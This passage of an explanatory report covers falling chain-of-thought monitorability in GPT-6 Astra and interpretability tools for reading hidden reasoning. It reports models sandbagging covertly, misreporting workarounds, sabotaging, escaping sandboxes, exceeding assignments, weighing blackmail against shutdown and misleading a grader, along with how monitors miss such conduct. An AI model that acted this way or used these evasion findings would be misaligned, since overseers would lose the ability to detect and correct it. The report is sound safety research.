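OpenAI found the increase in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The levels differ between OpenAI and AISI, so the two rows are not on the same scale, but both show a large rise. The rise began before Astra, since Sol already scored more than nine times as high as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test.

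Two of OpenAI's examples show that the benchmark mixes different abilities. In one, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while it solved a physics problem. It did so, and the calculation remained readable. In the other, it was asked who was known by a certain nickname and had to think about anything except the question. Astra described a quiet room with a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The text contained no reasoning about the question, so the answer must have come from the hidden states. OpenAI found that controllability and the ability to answer without a chain of thought rose together. Examples like the second suggest that this is because a model that can recall a fact at once can write anything in its chain of thought and still answer correctly.

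Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when nobody asked it to control or hide anything. Across most lengths, its chain of thought was less useful to a monitor than Sol's, and so was the combination of reasoning and actions. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty and more often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on monitorability in almost all the tests.

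Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length. That fits the first cause, reasoning done in hidden states, although OpenAI can't tell from these scores how much of the missing text Astra no longer needed and how much it just left out. The gap remained in the tests on destructive actions and the health questions, and in both the problem was misreporting. In a third test, on coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary programming, while Sol openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

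Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than Sol's. Part of this was real progress, because in two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in a test that asked both models to leak confidential figures, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the leak less skilfully, although OpenAI notes that Astra tried just as hard.

### When the instructions asked Astra to hide something

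OpenAI also gave Astra harmful side tasks or told it to perform badly, then removed those instructions from the record before the monitor read it. The table gives the outcomes in general terms.

| Task | Caught from the chain of thought alone | Caught when actions were visible too |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems | Less often than Sol | Nearly always |
| Escape from a sandbox | Less often at low reasoning effort | Always |
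| Attack on a planted target | Always, but substantially less often once Astra knew about the monitor | Always |
| Deliberately wrong answers about dangerous knowledge, with an instruction to avoid detection | Less than 11% | Close to 0% |
| Deliberately poor code, with an instruction to avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

For the first three tasks, a monitor that could see the actions hardly needed the reasoning, because sabotage and break-ins leave visible traces. OpenAI's results on these tasks are reassuring, except that the system it uses in practice sometimes didn't give Astra's sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team immediately.

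The last two tasks involve sandbagging, and they are more relevant to hidden reasoning. A wrong answer looks the same whether it is deliberate or an honest mistake, so a monitor looks for the difference in the chain of thought. A monitor looking specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors on the knowledge questions, even when Sol had instructions to avoid detection, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

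The sandbagging figures in the right-hand column come from a general monitor, the first stage of the system OpenAI uses in practice. It caught almost none of either model's wrong answers, even when the instructions didn't mention detection. Its failure on the knowledge questions is therefore only weak evidence of Astra's ability to hide. The fall from nearly 100% to under 11% is much stronger evidence, because the monitor and the task were the same in both cases.

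Sandbagging is also a small decision. By Subramani's guess, the simple kind needs no more hops than Astra can manage unseen.

A model could sandbag the monitorability tests. The monitor detected less of Astra's cheating on coding tasks when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. Sol's results hardly changed. Oddly, asking Astra to be more monitorable than usual didn't work. A model that could change its monitorability on its own initiative could make its developers overestimate how much they would see.

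### What the long calculations showed

The best evidence that long reasoning still appears in the chain of thought comes from a test in which OpenAI gave Astra and Sol a programming task and an unrelated maths problem, and told them to solve the problem and pass on the answer without being detected. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so Astra could not solve them in its hidden states. Astra solved some, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always noticed.

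OpenAI infers that Astra can't do steganography, which here means carrying out necessary reasoning in text that looks ordinary and unrelated. This supports the bottleneck argument in its strongest case, where a task requires thousands of tokens of reasoning. On such tasks, the reasoning appeared in the text and the monitor could recognise it.

But a maths problem stands out in a programming task, and the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics. Sabotage in a programming task would mostly require thinking about the program, which the monitor expects to see. The test shows that Astra can't disguise a long calculation as something else, but not that every long harmful task requires reasoning that looks harmful. OpenAI's hope that evasion is limited to tasks that need little reasoning depends on that second claim.

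### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies these results by noting that they come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, that there was no sign of steganography, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall.

The first is fair for most of the evasion results, which show what Astra can do when asked. It is less fair for the test with the planted target, where Astra was told to attack but not to hide, and merely learning that a monitor was reading its chain of thought made its attacks harder to detect. In the sandbagging tests, knowing about the monitor made no clear difference. The decline in ordinary monitorability also appeared without instructions to hide.

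The evidence for better alignment includes a simulation of 54,218 real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, against 73 of Sol's. Since Astra is harder to monitor, some of that drop could be misbehaviour the monitor missed. This probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because the misbehaviour involves visible actions, and Astra's actions were easier to read than Sol's.

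A bigger doubt is whether Astra behaved well because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned it, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. But this excludes only the suspicions that a model wrote down. A suspicion is simple enough to stay in the hidden states, so the check works less well for a model that writes less.

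Apollo Research had the same difficulty. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. About 41% of Astra's high-effort samples also expressed awareness of being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

AISI's alignment tests show that the chain of thought can still be informative. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited internet access. In the runs AISI examined more closely, Astra always discussed the limits of its assignment in its reasoning, including when it went on to cross them. A monitor reading that text would have had plenty of relevant evidence. AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's but generally understandable.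 It did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor in practice and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

OpenAI concluded that alignment is the main protection and monitoring an additional one. Those priorities are reasonable, but the two protections are not independent, because developers judge alignment partly by reading what models write and testing what they can do. Astra's results weaken confidence in both methods.

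### Why the text became less informative

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so pressure to please can reach the reasoning indirectly. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they don't write out any reasoning.

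According to the system card, Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which is puzzling because reinforcement learning had seemed in March to reduce controllability. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture had not caused the rise.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, co-written by Pachocki, that distinguished a model's ability to work without a chain of thought from its ability to control its chain of thought. The first improved with pretraining and some changes to the architecture. The second could increase through reinforcement learning and through training on text written by other models, so the March result does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

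The study is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement about architecture, which was about controllability, not hidden reasoning. It is harder to reconcile with Korbak's broader claim in September, reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, that architecture had not caused the fall in monitorability. If architecture can increase hidden reasoning, it is a possible cause of that fall, although the study alone does not show that it was the cause in Astra.

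OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia's report on the study, one reason is that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. Control may be necessary for some kinds of deception, but a model also has to identify what would reveal the deception.

### Pachocki's position and his critics

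Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations, but he says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He thinks better training methods might restore some of that ability. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain progress, and he hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until they agree on shared safety standards.

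Several critics think this concedes too much to justify continuing. Before the release, Marcus argued in *Red Alert* (2026) that better monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was adopting techniques that could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the attack, said that the lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation". The system card supports their concern that monitoring is getting harder, but it doesn't show that monitoring could become impossible, since monitors that also had access to actions still caught nearly all the sabotage.

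People at OpenAI raised similar worries. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Korbak, who was "deeply worried" and saw no good substitute for reading the chain of thought. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, called for companies to agree on shared limits so that they don't compete by making models harder to monitor.

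OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI did not define the limit. Without a number, or at least a named test that a model has to pass, nobody outside the company can tell whether a new model has crossed it.

### From October to December 2026

OpenAI then moved to rely less on the text alone. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read the model's activations. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, another model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and passes suspicious cases to an investigating agent that can reconstruct what happened. The system detected suspicious behaviour in a simulation of an earlier incident involving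 Hugging Face. That kind of misbehaviour leaves traces in actions, so the result is little evidence of whether the system would detect sandbagging.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, continued the trend. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI reports that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, it evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better in some tests, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The blogger expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon "where it matters". That may already be true for sandbagging, but it isn't yet true for long tasks with visible actions.

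In a December proposal, draganover collects evidence that models get better at hidden reasoning as their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls. The proposal calls for all frontier companies to publish how the two are related in their models. That would let outsiders anticipate a loss of monitorability before a model had finished training, but wouldn't prevent it.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to reverse the loss of monitorability. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. They tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful, including one trained to hide its reasoning from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

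The method puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought, something OpenAI has committed not to do with its frontier models. A text can also predict an output without revealing the reason for it, as "I will answer B" does. And if a model can do a task in its hidden states, the training may teach it to write an account of its reasoning without making its answer depend on that account.

Developers could also keep reasoning in the text by using a smaller model that writes more. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a relatively small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one, and was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

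## Can hidden planning be read from the activations instead?

When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to give wrong answers covertly, its chain of thought rarely revealed that it was doing so. The decision to answer wrongly must still have left some trace in its hidden states. A developer can record every number in those states, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. Researchers train probes to detect one thing at a time, break hidden states into features and trace how the features influence each other, or translate hidden states into words. With each method, they have found things that models did not write down, but none is reliable enough yet to replace a readable chain of thought.

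### Asking one question with a probe

Probes need very little compute, so a developer can run them on every token a model writes. OpenAI's layered detection system uses them as its first layer. Researchers have also used them to predict tool calls and, with Tele-Lens, final answers.

But someone has to choose what to probe for and supply labelled examples. To train a probe for sandbagging, developers need hidden states from cases where they know the model sandbagged, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to sandbag. The probe might not respond when a model sandbags without being told to, and it would not detect a plan to leak data. It might also detect information that the model never uses, as probes did with rhymes at the newline.

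### Tracing an answer that Claude had already worked out

Researchers can look for features without deciding in advance what to test for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a hidden state into features, and a transcoder does much the same for a layer's computation. An attribution graph estimates which features led to a given output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to study an odd case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

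In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, so it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. When it replied, its attention retrieved both its own answer and the tool's, but gave more weight to its own. The graph suggests a simpler explanation than the plan to deceive the user that someone might have suspected from the transcript alone.

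Such a graph covers one output on one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues found that many prompts yield little insight. Features alone are easier to use at scale. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. But an SAE may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its own training data, and someone still has to work out what each feature means.

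### Words a model has in mind but does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

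$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what a state tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one particular text.

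Each word also has a direction in the hidden state. To test whether the model uses a word, the researchers exchange it for another. If the columns of $V$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", then $c = V^{\dagger}h$ gives the amount of each in the state ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and the new state is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the state stays the same.

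| Task | Word found | Replaced by | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" | spider | ant | 8 | 6 |
| Second line after "The soldier marched into the night," | fight | light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Chinese opposite of the word for "small" | big | long | the Chinese word for "big" | the Chinese word for "long" |

In the couplet, replacing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, but it is a single example.

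In a larger test, the researchers wrote 50 two-hop questions and replaced each unwritten intermediate with another of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model apparently used the intermediate before it had the answer. This timing suggests the swaps didn't work merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some "8". Given $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, Opus 4.5 represented 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

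The lens can also reveal reasoning unrelated to the text. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about an old painting while silently computing $3^2 - 2$. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the list contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". A monitor reading only the copied sentence would have seen no sign of the calculation.

### The workspace and what bypasses it

Gurnee and colleagues compare these words to a global workspace, a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. To test the comparison, they made the same swap in prompts with different questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer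 changed to match the swap in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

The workspace holds around 25 words at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states, but most of the reasoning still seems to happen there. The researchers built a probe for the intermediate answer in each of 90 two-hop questions and split each probe into a workspace part and a remainder. Swapping the workspace part changed the model's answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the workspace words fixed. So a probe can respond mostly to information that plays little part in the model's reasoning.

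Other computations bypass the workspace. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the workspace. That would be a problem with an agent that habitually favours convenient results, because it may never represent "bias" or "hide" as a word.

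The lens also has simpler limits. Some of its word lists make no sense. It can only show concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words in a list relate, so a list containing "blackmail" doesn't show whether the model is planning to blackmail someone or only represents blackmail as an option.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

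Interventions can help answer that question. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 found evidence of an executive's affair and learned that he planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that this was a test. When the researchers removed words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its workspace, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

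In most of those runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so the suspicion was only one reason for its good behaviour. OpenAI could check Astra's behaviour only by excluding tasks where a model wrote down such a suspicion. Removing the suspicion from the hidden states would be a stronger test, provided the lens identifies the right words.

A model may also have less control over its workspace than over its text. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a particular thing while copying a sentence, the word for it still nearly always appeared in the workspace. Astra, by contrast, can keep a question out of its chain of thought while it works out the answer. But the researchers didn't train Sonnet to evade the lens, and a newer model might have more control.

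### Turning a hidden state into sentences

As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, tools such as SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state $h$ into a description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild $h$ from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

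$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state $\bar{h}$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also tried the method on the carrot couplet, using Opus 4.6. At the newline after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt one hidden state from the original description and another from the edited one. They added the difference between the two to Claude's real state at the newline. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some results were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This extends the evidence for planning at the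 newline to a much larger Claude model, but the researchers reported only how often the ending changed, not whether the words before it led up to the new rhyme.

They also checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without writing so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, and a grader counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted as test-aware, and both were about designing tests. The rate of test-aware responses was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 had never written that it suspected a test.

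The rate generally fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic, which supports their interpretation. But the rate isn't the probability that Claude believes it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than Claude's own text did, probably because 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long response.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

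The descriptions contain many false statements. Researchers can check the statements about the text Claude was reading. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are plausible 64% of the time when they concern the theme of the text, 28% when they name a person or thing, and 24% when they give a detail. Nobody can measure the error rate for claims about what Claude is thinking, because there is no independent record of its thoughts.

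The outside researchers also examined how training starts. The copy that writes descriptions produces nonsense at first, so developers train it on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at a given point. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one from normal guesses and one from guesses they had told Claude to make false.

| Starting guesses | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
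|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible, so a good reconstruction score is no evidence that a description is true. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both descriptions usually quote the last token correctly, which accounts for much of the reconstruction. However, Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the Opus 4.6 autoencoder makes far more plausible claims.

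Training did remove some errors. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. So training removes padding that is the same everywhere but may keep false details that vary with the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens, since repeated claims are more often true, and then checking those themes with another method. They did this with the rigged tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every hidden state in a 10,000-token response at just one layer would take five million tokens.

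### In Anthropic's safety assessments

Anthropic tried several of these tools in its February 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, including SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about a hidden state). In the later audit of Mythos Preview, natural language autoencoders helped explain a case where the model had used a macro despite an instruction not to, and had set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The autoencoders' descriptions of its hidden states mentioned misleading a grader, but its written output did not.

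In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated it knew these were transgressions. Its text did not always show its awareness of tests and grading, and was also denser and harder to interpret than earlier models' text.

These findings can inform a safety assessment, but they aren't a reliable way to detect hidden planning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of Anthropic's evaluators come from the same model family and may share its assumptions. The objection also applies to the autoencoders, since Claude models write the starting guesses, produce the descriptions and judge whether those descriptions are true.

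### Better internal tools or more readable text?

Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, argues that developers should put more effort into monitoring internal states. At a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026, some participants hoped to make models do all their thinking in text, and some wanted a ban on recurrent architectures. Potts considers the first goal unattainable because every forward pass may compute far more than its output token shows. Developers adopted written reasoning to make models more capable, so Potts expects them to choose capability over readability if the two conflict.

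Potts still regards the chain of thought as a useful safeguard, perhaps a critical one, and has little confidence that existing interpretability tools will be enough. Potts therefore disagrees less than it might seem with people such as Korbak, who sees no good substitute for the text. The error rates support Korbak's caution about relying on internal tools now, and Astra's sandbagging supports Potts's point that the chain of thought can reveal nothing when it matters.

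The approaches can also support each other. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Sonnet 4.5's workspace, its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, so an internal tool has less to find when the model writes out its reasoning. Interpretability can help keep a model readable, as it did with DiffusionGemma's hidden vectors. Engels and colleagues distinguish understanding snapshots of a computation from understanding how the model gets from one to the next. A list of words provides only the snapshots.

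Training can affect both methods. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in its workspace even when no reflection was requested. Its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they removed the new words. The hidden words reflected a real improvement here, but the experiment shows that training on text can change what an internal monitor detects.

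The two positions conflict over designs that let hidden reasoning continue from token to token. A developer who trusted tools for reading activations could accept such a design for its modest gain in performance. With today's tools, the developer would be replacing text that people can read with descriptions whose specific claims are wrong most of the time.
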